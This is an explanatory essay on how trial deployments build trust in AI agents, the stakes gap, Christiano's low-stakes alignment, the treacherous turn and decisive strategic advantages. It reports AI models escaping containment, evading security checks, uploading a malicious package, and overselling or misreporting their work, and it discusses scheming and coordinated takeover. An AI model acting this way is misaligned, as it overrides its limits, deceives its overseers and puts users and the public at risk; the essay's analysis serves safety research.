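# The stakes gap between trial tasks and a decisive opportunity to defect

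## How trial deployments are meant to build trust in an AI

A trial deployment is a period of real but limited use in which an AI's conduct determines whether it gets more access. Companies that build advanced AI systems rely on these trials because laboratory tests miss a good deal, and because giving a new system full access to a business on its first day would be reckless. Shopkeepers did much the same long before computers, letting a new clerk work the till for some months before telling him the combination of the safe.

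This section concerns trials of AI agents. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank account, sometimes for days without a person approving each step. The agent runs on a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through a training process that gradually adjusts them, making outputs that match good examples or earn high scores more likely. Developers can therefore shape a model's behaviour fairly well while remaining unsure of the reasons for it. For example, an agent's payment records would look the same whether it pays invoices correctly because training gave it something like a concern for correct accounts or because paying them correctly currently earns approval.

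### Misalignment, defection and scheming

An AI is misaligned if it has aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. An aim here is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about across many different circumstances, and it doesn't imply consciousness or malice. Suppose developers train a bookkeeping agent by rewarding it whenever the books balance. The agent might learn to keep accurate books, but it might also learn to invent entries until the totals agree, in which case it is misaligned.

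An agent's principal is whoever the agent works for. An agent defects when it acts against its principal's interests for its own ends after the principal has extended trust. It schemes when it behaves well in order to gain trust or access that will later serve its own aims. Many misaligned agents would never scheme. For example, an agent that invents ledger entries may do so openly from its first day, and an accountant will probably catch it quickly. To scheme, an agent has to recognize that people are judging it, that their judgement determines what it can do later, and that the later access is worth some restraint now.

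Developers usually answer a fault by retraining. They collect cases of the bad behaviour, turn them into tests and training material, train the model further until it behaves properly, check it on fresh cases and put the new version in place of the old one. In one respect this beats any remedy an employer has over a clerk, since every running copy of a model uses the same weights and one correction reaches them all. But retraining only helps if somebody notices the fault, if the developers are still in a position to replace the model, and if the damage in the meantime is bearable. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, built his formal definition of a low-stakes setting around that bearable interval.)

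### Ten thousand small tasks

A firm might install an AI agent to keep its books. At first, the agent only matches receipts to invoices, corrects ledger entries, and pays bills of up to $200. A human accountant checks its work, and the bank can reverse a wrong payment. After 10,000 of these tasks without a serious fault, the firm offers the agent control of the whole payment system, including every account and the authority to move any sum. In this approach, called graduated trust, an agent gets more access as its record grows. A cautious firm would add more steps in between, but the last step would still give the agent full control of payments.

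The clean record lets the firm estimate an upper limit on how often the agent commits serious faults. Suppose the agent commits them at a fixed rate *p* per task, independently of other tasks, and the accountant spots every one. The chance of a clean run of 10,000 tasks is then (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is below 5% if *p* is higher than about 0.0003. So the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent commits fewer than about three serious faults per 10,000 tasks, which would be a good record for many human bookkeepers.

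Applying the figure to the payment system assumes that the new work resembles the old and that the fault rate stays the same when the agent gains far more power. The second assumption is often reasonable for honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads decimal points will misread them on large invoices too. It is much less reasonable for theft, because someone who would never steal $200 might well steal $20 million, and a sensible thief would pass up the $200 to protect a chance at the larger sum.

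### Staged access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Something close to this arrangement is already in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a new model into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outside customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage, and that the review covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

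During research, OpenAI keeps the model in closed-off computing environments without an internet connection. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring at this stage because it says it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then start using the model for their ordinary work, which gives it access to the internet and to the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and runs alignment tests before allowing it. Some of these tests replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. During staff use, OpenAI monitors everything the model produces. This stage is a full trial deployment because the model's behavior in real work informs the decision on release. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use.

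OpenAI's stages don't raise the stakes as steadily as the bookkeeping example does. Public release exposes far more people to the model, but staff use is when the model first gets access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Some of the most sensitive access therefore comes in the middle of the sequence, as part of the test.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, will experiment with a delay at a different point. Each model that "advances the frontier" will be held back for 14 days after training before Anthropic uses it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay among other measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through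 the present period safely. He presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He would like a legally required delay to start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency free to lengthen it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress. He estimates a delay of about two months for the 60-to-90-day version. Both figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

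The wait is a fairly weak way to build trust. Lotz describes the condition as a number of days, so a model can't fail it. Evaluators could use the time to find problems, but any trust gained that way would come from their work rather than from the wait itself. Anthropic's choice to hold back capabilities research is more informative. A model that helps build its successors could pass its own faults on to them, so in terms of the example, capabilities research is much closer to the payment system than to the receipts.

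### What trials catch

Trials find problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access. Earlier models had tended to stop and report back when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way past the barrier around it and then published them on a public site. In another, it got round a security check through a series of steps that could each pass as acceptable on its own.

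OpenAI's existing evaluations had not picked up this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had noticed that its models lost track of their instructions during long sessions, so it trained the new model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

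A small set of replays and some quiet weeks are modest evidence that the repair worked. The episode is much stronger evidence that trials are useful, because people found real faults that laboratory tests had missed, while access was still limited and retraining was available as a remedy.

The faults OpenAI describes were overreach rather than defection, because the model took unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's own goal. It also worked around the security check openly, saying so in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, so a monitor or an attentive colleague could catch it.

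Trials are good at catching incompetence, careless misconduct and any other fault that shows at the stakes of the trial tasks. Whether a trial catches a fault also depends on how often the fault occurs. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks is almost certain to appear in a trial of 10,000, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The firm would need a longer trial to catch the second fault reliably, but a longer trial does at least help when a fault is missed only because it is rare.

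All of this assumes that the trial really is limited, and if containment fails, the trial can do more harm than its designers planned for. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July 2026, in which models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On September 20 an agent in training again reached the internet through a gap in its containment. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

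### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of what a trial might fail to catch. He argued that confining a new AI and releasing it after a long enough period of cooperation would not reliably screen out a hostile one, because good behaviour in confinement is useful to almost any AI that wants to get out. A hostile AI that can plan ahead would behave as well as a well-meaning one while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It would stop cooperating once it was strong enough that nobody could prevent it from getting its way. In Bostrom's account, this means it is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. He called the switch the treacherous turn.

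Bostrom also described a version without a long deception, in which an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being helpful, so it is sincerely helpful. Later it becomes able to act on the sponsor's brain directly, which achieves the same aim more reliably. Its good record reflected the options it had while it was weak. In the bookkeeper's case, the equivalent is an agent that aims for high ratings from its reviewers and earns them with good work, until control of the payments lets it buy the ratings instead.

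Suppose, for illustration, that the firm starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that its agent is competent and well-meaning, a 10% chance that it is careless and commits a visible fault once in 1,000 tasks, and a 10% chance that it is hostile but patient enough to behave faultlessly throughout the trial. A careless agent would complete 10,000 tasks without a fault only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the clean trial almost rules out carelessness. The well-meaning agent and the patient one would both pass every time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the firm should now put 89% on the well-meaning agent and 11% on the hostile one. The trial has made the agent look far more competent, but it has also slightly raised the probability of hostility, because the two remaining possibilities now share the 10% that had been assigned to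 carelessness.

The 10% figure is made up, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that a hostile agent is likely. The calculation also assumes that this agent is perfectly patient. If it defected once in 1,000 tasks, the trial would be as likely to expose it as to expose the careless agent. Whether real AI systems could be that patient, and that good at recognizing a decisive opportunity, is partly an empirical question.

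One objection to trials themselves remains. The firm could safely let its agent pay small bills because nothing very bad could happen, and for the same reason the agent gave up very little by behaving well. The stakes gap is the difference between the most an AI could gain or destroy in a trial and the most it could gain or destroy once trusted. A trial that is safe to fail seems bound to leave such a gap. How much can the firm learn from 10,000 honest small payments about what its agent will do when it first has the chance to cause irreversible harm?

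## Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment failures

The firm could tolerate its bookkeeping agent's mistakes because each bill was small and the developers could retrain the agent before it paid many more. Christiano's definition in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) uses the same two conditions. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes failure, one or a few decisions cause unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system.

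Christiano wanted to isolate a part of the alignment problem that researchers could work on separately. When no small group of decisions matters much, developers can let a system make mistakes, train it on them and continue. The main remaining difficulty is telling good decisions from bad ones. But the condition is demanding, because it fails if AI systems could corrupt their own training or seize resources from people before developers could retrain them.

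### Christiano's formula

Suppose an AI receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and answers with outputs y[1] to y[T]. For the bookkeeper, an input might be an invoice and the output a payment. Christiano writes U[t](y) for the expected utility, or overall value of the outcome, if the AI gives output y at step t and then makes every later decision as an aligned model would. The difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) is therefore the expected utility gained or lost by choosing one output over the other at that single step, including all later consequences.

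The bound ρ is an upper limit on this difference, so no single decision can do more damage than ρ. This limit can be far larger than the amount on the invoice. For example, if an agent posts the firm's bank password on a public website, it hasn't paid anyone, but acting flawlessly from then on won't recover the money thieves take.

The latency k measures the delay before correction. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k. If k is 1,000, the AI makes about 1,000 decisions before training on a mistake at step t changes its behavior.

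Christiano's goal is for the AI's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the AI makes more decisions. He considers the bound meaningful only if ρk, roughly the damage an AI can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

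### Why retraining is enough when the stakes are low

Christiano's argument comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they work. The central quantity in that field is regret, which is how much worse a system did than a better one would have done in its place. The argument is easiest to follow when k is 1.

Suppose an aligned bookkeeper can take over from the agent at any moment. If the bookkeeper makes all three of the day's decisions, the firm ends up with $100. If the agent makes the first decision before handing over, the firm ends up with $99, so that decision costs $1. If the agent makes the first two, the firm still ends up with $99, so the second decision costs nothing. If the agent makes all three, the firm ends up with $97, so the third decision costs $2. The total shortfall of $3 is the sum of these costs.

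The same thing works for any number of steps. Write y*[t] for the output an aligned model would give at step t. Then U[t+1](y*[t+1]) equals U[t](y[t]), because both describe the same history, with the agent in charge up to step t and an aligned model in charge afterwards. When the per-step differences are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = the sum, over every step t, of U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

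Every term on the right concerns a situation the agent actually met, so developers can train on the inputs that arrive and don't need to foresee every unusual invoice. Suppose the firm buys a German company whose invoices use a comma as the decimal point, and the agent starts misreading them. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in the inputs distributional shift. It is usually a serious problem, but here it only adds to the firm's running costs. If a decision can cost at most $1 and k is 1,000, the first 1,000 mistakes cost no more than $1,000, and the retrained model should then do better.

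The √T comes from a known result about stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights. Each adjustment is meant to lower the loss, which measures how bad the output was. If the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with no low points other than the bottom), total regret against the best fixed model grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps.

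Christiano's argument assumes that developers can calculate U[t](y) exactly, which amounts to having a perfect objective. Nobody can do this, since the right decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, so he settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. The argument also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and he has no proof for the non-convex case. He argues that when training misses the best solution, it hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why the aligned model isn't much harder to find.

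One commenter doubted this, suggesting that the fair comparison might be with whatever people would otherwise use, such as human staff, who could outperform the best model that training can find. The bound is therefore a plausible target for real AI systems, but it has not been proven for them.

### A dollar and a billion dollars

If ρ is $1 and k is 1,000, then ignoring constants, the bound allows a total shortfall of $1 million after a million decisions (√T = 1,000), or $1 per decision. No decision could cost more than $1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. After 100 million decisions, the total allowance rises to $10 million, but the average falls to $0.10, and the guarantee becomes useful. Faster correction also helps. If k were 10, the average allowance would be $0.01 after the first million decisions.

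If a single decision in the series could cost $1 billion, ρ becomes $1 billion for the whole series because it is a maximum, even if every other decision is still worth a dollar. After 100 million decisions, the bound then allows an average shortfall of $100 million per decision. The agent would need to make 10^26 decisions to bring that back to $0.10.

Even then, the agent could lose the billion on its first afternoon and still satisfy the regret bound, because the bound averages early mistakes over a long run of good decisions. Those later decisions would not help a firm that the loss had already bankrupted.

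### Handling catastrophes

For Christiano, the other half of the alignment problem is handling catastrophes. In 2021 he wrote that he didn't quite know how to formulate it, although he had made a serious attempt in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). There he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

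In that model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which leaves a transcript of what it observed and did. An oracle, perhaps a human inspector, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, developers can consult the oracle as often as they like, including on invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent acts in the real world. During a real episode there is no time to consult it, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure. Christiano therefore scores a method on the probability of catastrophe and on the reward the agent earns if none occurs.

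With unlimited computing power, developers could solve the problem by searching every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, adding that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until the search finds nothing. There are too many environments for this to work in practice, so Christiano proposed replacing the search with an adversary, a second system rewarded for constructing situations in which the agent fails. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has lost N games in a row. This is a form of adversarial training, and Christiano didn't think it could work on its own.

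The oracle is another weak point because a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human inspector. Christiano therefore wanted a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the agent under training. A commenter also questioned his assumption that some policies avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe however the agent behaves. The oracle would instead have to judge whether the agent's actions were knowably bad, which is harder than judging outcomes.

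Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training on a small-scale version of the problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write one more without injuring any of the characters. A classifier screened the proposed sentences, and any injury it missed counted as a catastrophe.

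They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages of fan fiction and their continuations. Then they attacked it in three rounds, retraining it as they went. In the first round, contractors wrote sentences that described injuries but passed the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those sentences. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After adversarial training, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

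Doubling the time to 44 minutes is a real improvement, but it is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker. The final classifier showed no visible gain on ordinary story passages, where it and the original each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences. The researchers had set the threshold so cautiously that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) conceded that the work "fell well short" of its aim, a system that never produced a description of an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that the original announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one team member created a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly submitted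 borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few obvious ones. The team also suspected that it had partly learned to recognize the distinctive style of the attacks.

Redwood Research's task had another flaw as a model of AI catastrophe. A small classifier could fail just by not understanding a sentence, whereas hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings takes great skill. An AI capable of that presumably understands what it is doing and could choose not to do it. Redwood saw this as a reason for optimism, and the team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. The project is some evidence that high-stakes reliability is hard to achieve, but only weak evidence that it is out of reach, since the models were small and the team thought it had made avoidable mistakes.

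### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is finding an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which is getting a system that actually pursues it. Low-stakes alignment roughly corresponds to outer alignment, because retraining on a good objective should be enough when individual errors do little harm. But the bookkeeping agent could have a serious inner fault, such as a hidden interest in its own ratings, and still be in a low-stakes setting as long as it only pays small bills.

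Christiano told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he preferred to divide the problem by stakes because "it's impossible to mess things up super fast" is an assumption about the world in which the AI operates. Researchers who make it still have to do all the work of designing the AI. Assuming that the AI will adopt whatever objective its developers train it on is more like assuming a magical ingredient, and researchers who start there may end up with designs that depend mostly on that assumption.

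The stakes determine whether a system's average-case or worst-case performance matters. In the same interview with Filan, Christiano described an AI that behaves well except that once in every quadrillion decisions it starts killing people. Its average performance is superb, and no realistic amount of testing would reveal the fault. The disaster can happen without any change in the inputs, because enough ordinary decisions will eventually include the fatal one. When no decision can do much damage, good average performance is enough.

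Nor does low-stakes mean small. A mistaken transfer of $20 million may cost very little if the bank can reverse it the same afternoon, while the only copy of a family photograph is a small thing and gone for good once an agent deletes it. What counts towards ρ is the loss that remains after people have done what they can to repair it. (Restricting an AI to actions that people can undo is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.)

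### A drug dose, an email and a million copies

A hospital might let an agent set drug doses. The agent could do better than the doctors on average, but one wrong dose can kill a patient, and retraining the model the next week can't undo that. This is a high-stakes setting because a single mistake can do serious, irreversible harm. The mistake gives the agent no new power, though, and the hospital can switch it off the same day, so many high-stakes failures involve no decisive opportunity to defect. If a pharmacist checks every dose before a nurse gives it, and reliably catches the errors, the same mistake only causes a delay of a few minutes.

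Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails could go to the wrong person without much consequence. Sending the plans for an unannounced merger to the wrong person could do serious harm, even though it involves the same action in the same program. Holding outgoing mail until a person approves it would make emailing those plans much safer.

Many copies of one model are a harder case. Suppose a company runs a million copies, each copy places a single order worth up to $100 within an hour, and retraining takes longer than that. Then k, the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, is at least a million, and the company could lose $100 million in that time. Since the copies share their weights, they are likely to share any fault, and their combined damage can exceed the total value of their orders. If the orders crash a market and cost $10 billion, the average cost is $10,000 per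 order. At least one order must have cost that much given the orders before it, so ρ, the most a single decision can cost, is at least $10,000 rather than $100.

In all of these cases, the stakes depend on what a decision can affect and who can step in before the damage spreads. A task's name is a poor guide to its stakes, even if it is called a "test". Anthropic investigated several incidents in 2026 in which Claude models took part in supposed tests while connected to the real internet. It found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and were willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Strangers could have installed the package long before anyone retrained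 the model.

### Does the assumption hide the hard part?

Some of Christiano's first readers suspected that he had assumed away too much. One of them, reviewing the essay for a newsletter on alignment research, liked the low-stakes assumption as a way to set distributional shift aside, but thought that other assumptions would give equally clean problems, such as assuming that the AI is trying to pursue the true objective. He also noted that assuming low stakes rules out cases where an AI tampers with its own reward or takes over its training, which many people consider the central problem.

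Christiano answered that "trying to pursue the true objective" has no clear meaning when several objectives fit the training examples equally well. But low stakes is a claim about a real problem, and a researcher can't reinterpret it to justify a bad design. If a training method itself introduces high stakes, that is a failure of the method. He admitted that this argument isn't perfect, because U depends partly on how the AI is trained. The reviewer accepted most of this and rewrote his opinion.

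Another commenter joked that he could split physics research into low stakes and handling catastrophes too. His more substantial worry was that, although a continually retrained model never has to make a big leap to unfamiliar situations, the people or programs that score its decisions do. If they can't recognize good conduct in each new situation, retraining will teach the model the wrong thing.

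The difficulty of scoring decisions seems to be the stronger complaint. Christiano was open about setting catastrophes aside, and he never expected the low-stakes assumption to hold for advanced AI in general. He also warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understood. The scoring problem is easier to overlook, because assuming a "perfect objective" means assuming that decisions can be scored correctly. The firm's accountant can check a payment against an invoice, but it is harder to judge whether the agent's five-year tax plan is any good.

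### Is the low-stakes half solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's essay thought that developers could now "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment. He considered existing techniques good enough, although edge cases meant he didn't expect anything close to a formal proof. He also concluded that outer alignment was mostly solved. As some support, he noted that more of the scenarios people worry about now involve a deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly.

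In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On very hard tasks the models quite commonly cheated, and their write-ups sometimes convinced a second AI reviewing the work that it was sound. If he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

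Greenblatt's experience isn't typical, because he was pushing the models close to their limits, often for long stretches without supervision. He saw no sign of coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage. He mainly blames training that rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to check. If he is right, the fault lies in the half of the problem that the reviewer had declared solved.

A reader who replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* explained that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. When the grader can't distinguish success from the appearance of success, both get the same reward, and the appearance is usually easier to produce. For the regret argument, this means that retraining should reduce the errors a grader can detect, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce errors that receive full marks.

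Other users in that discussion had similar complaints. One wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in his code and then called the failing test an old problem. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had found Claude adjusting parameters to make his plots match instead of looking for the real mistakes. An employee of an AI company disputed the larger conclusion, arguing that current models don't scheme or seek power strategically, and that they generally admit what they did when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed. The two positions are compatible because a model can hand in misleading work without having any plan against its developers.

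Some of this may have improved since April. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 considerably better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started, and Anthropic announced further progress on many of these behaviours with Opus 4.7. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. He thought similar misbehaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

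More recent complaints are harder to interpret. Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) discusses a run of claims in November that Claude silently sabotages people's projects, especially in machine learning. Anthropic had deliberately held back some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. With the earlier Fable 5, it had weakened the model's help with such work without telling users, a policy it dropped after criticism. Bad machine-learning code from Claude may therefore be the result of a design decision, an ordinary mistake or an alignment fault. Asking Claude won't settle which, because, as Breunig warns, its apology isn't evidence of anything.

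Developers' own audits should in principle be cleaner evidence, but models can treat these as tests too. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

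The claim of success is reasonable for work that people or programs can check easily, because developers can see the faults and train against them. It looks premature for work that is hard to judge, even if each decision is harmless. The claim never covered catastrophes. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in its model as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By September, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* makes a similar distinction between the parts of alignment that are proving easier than people feared and the hardest problem, which remains untouched.

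Everyday faults could also make catastrophic ones more likely. Greenblatt argues that training rewards models for gaming their tasks, while companies choose the training methods whose models behave well in use. Together, these pressures favour a model that games its training and hides this afterwards. A schemer would fit that description, but so would some less dangerous models.

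## What would make an opportunity decisive, and whether one must arise

Developers can retrain a model that games its training, provided somebody notices in time. A decisive opportunity is a chance for the agent to defect for a large payoff, where success would be irreversible and would end people's ability to correct the AI, including by retraining it.

The payoff from defecting depends on the agent's own aims and has to be compared with what the agent would get by behaving. Suppose an agent values a successful defection at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued good behaviour at 20. It does better by defecting if its chance of success is above 20%. If it valued success at only 25, it would need a chance above 80%. The agent has to rely on its own estimate of the odds, so it may pass up a real opportunity or act on one that doesn't exist.

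The other two marks overlap, because if nobody can ever correct the AI again, the loss of control is irreversible. But harm can also be permanent while people still control the AI, as with the hospital agent's fatal drug dose.

### Short of taking over the world

The clearest decisive opportunity is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an agent has one depends on its situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks.

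An AI could want much less than this. Sotala (2018) suggests in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that a defecting AI might only be trying to act more autonomously and protect itself from more powerful AIs. An opportunity to secure that independence permanently would be decisive even if the AI ruled nobody. Sotala also describes an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. If the survivors can still shut it down, its opportunity wasn't decisive, even though the result was a catastrophe.

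A model's weights leaving the laboratory is a harder case. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. If a model copies itself out, the developers can retrain the copies they hold but not the one that escaped, and they may never be sure they have found every copy. Still, people may be able to shut the escaped copies down or deny them money and computers. The escape becomes decisive only if the copies gain power faster than people can take it away. If people steal the weights instead, the file is just as hard to recover, but the model hasn't defected and may have gained nothing.

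A model might also shape its successor's values. One reader of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) imagined a model that behaves well while planting its own goals in the training data it produces for the next generation. If the developers found out, they could still shut the models down and start again from older weights. But if the new models train and audit their own successors, the developers may never find out. No single act in this sequence has to look decisive, so a definition built around one opportunity fits it poorly.

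### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage as roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four kinds, according to how many AIs would have to act and whether they would have to work together.

The simplest kind of decisive opportunity is a unilateral advantage, where one agent could take over without help from any other AI. Disaster then requires only that this agent tries. Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as one agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world, so a company's million copies of a model might be a single agent. Copies that each cared only about their own fate would be separate agents.

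Carlsmith doesn't think a unilateral advantage has to arise. People could prevent one by keeping the rest of the world, including its other AIs and its defences, strong enough relative to any single AI. He thinks they should aim for this, though it would be difficult if an agent could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of its rivals.

A group of agents has a coordination advantage if they are able to coordinate and could take over together. It leads to disaster if they all choose to attempt a takeover and do coordinate. He considers this kind of advantage harder to avoid, and thinks some group of AIs will probably get one eventually if development continues unabated.

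AIs could also overwhelm people without working together or even communicating. A set of AIs has a short-term correlation advantage if humans would lose control should all of them seek power within a fairly short period. A war might make a power grab more promising for all of them at once, or one AI's visible rebellion might tempt others to join in for a share of the gains. Cutting off communication wouldn't prevent this, so Carlsmith thinks a correlation advantage is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage. But disaster would still require the AIs to make the same choice at about the same time, which would be very unlikely if they had to act at the same instant.

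With a long-term correlation advantage, the agents' separate bids for power can be further apart in time and still add up to disaster. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people have had half a year to deal with the first. That extra time makes a long-term advantage easier to avoid than a short-term one. But it would also be more worrying if it existed, because even loosely related failures could then be enough. Slow correction would make it possible, much as a long latency raises the losses in Christiano's formula.

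### Using AIs to guard other AIs

Preventing a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. Carlsmith imagines that developers build Agent A, which is so capable that only other powerful AIs can hold it in check. For example, stopping a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman defender, and supervising an assistant whose work no person can follow may require another AI that can. If these other AIs are all that prevents Agent A from taking control of the world, then they and Agent A could presumably take control together.

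The last step doesn't strictly follow, because a coordination advantage requires agents that *can* coordinate. A cashier and a security guard could rob a shop together, but they would struggle to plan it if they worked different shifts and could only communicate through the manager. Similarly, the guards may have no private channel to Agent A. Carlsmith thinks research on how AIs coordinate is neglected, and that blocking coordination could be an important defence against AIs only somewhat more capable than people. He is less hopeful about highly superintelligent agents working in settings that humans can't understand.

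The starting premise isn't certain either. People, AI systems that aren't agents, or ordinary software whose properties people can verify could do some of the guarding. Defence may also be much easier than attack. Carlsmith still thinks developers will probably eventually build an agent that only other AI agents can restrain. And keeping the guards apart wouldn't remove the risk of a correlation advantage.

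Two readers of his essay objected to the framing. The first doubted that anyone can work out how future agents will behave without studying real ones. He argued that a phone assistant everyone relied on for directions would have sounded like a threat to the world fifty years ago, but nobody worries about Siri coordinating to send people the wrong way. Another reader replied that Siri isn't capable of that kind of coordination. The second critic thought people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, because human control may shrink as AI becomes more capable. People might start a process that they can't stop, or that they could stop but won't. In that scenario, an agent might never face a decisive opportunity to defect, so even a perfect test for defection wouldn't detect the danger.

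### What "first critical try" means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI so capable that, if it were misaligned, it would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. Carlsmith connects the phrase to the first decisive strategic advantage, because survival then starts to depend on what the AI chooses to do rather than on what it can do.

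He also points out that the lack of a second chance is frightening only when the first has a reasonable chance of going wrong. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water is poisoned, the drinker doesn't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. A small scientific experiment beside a supervolcano could be much the same.

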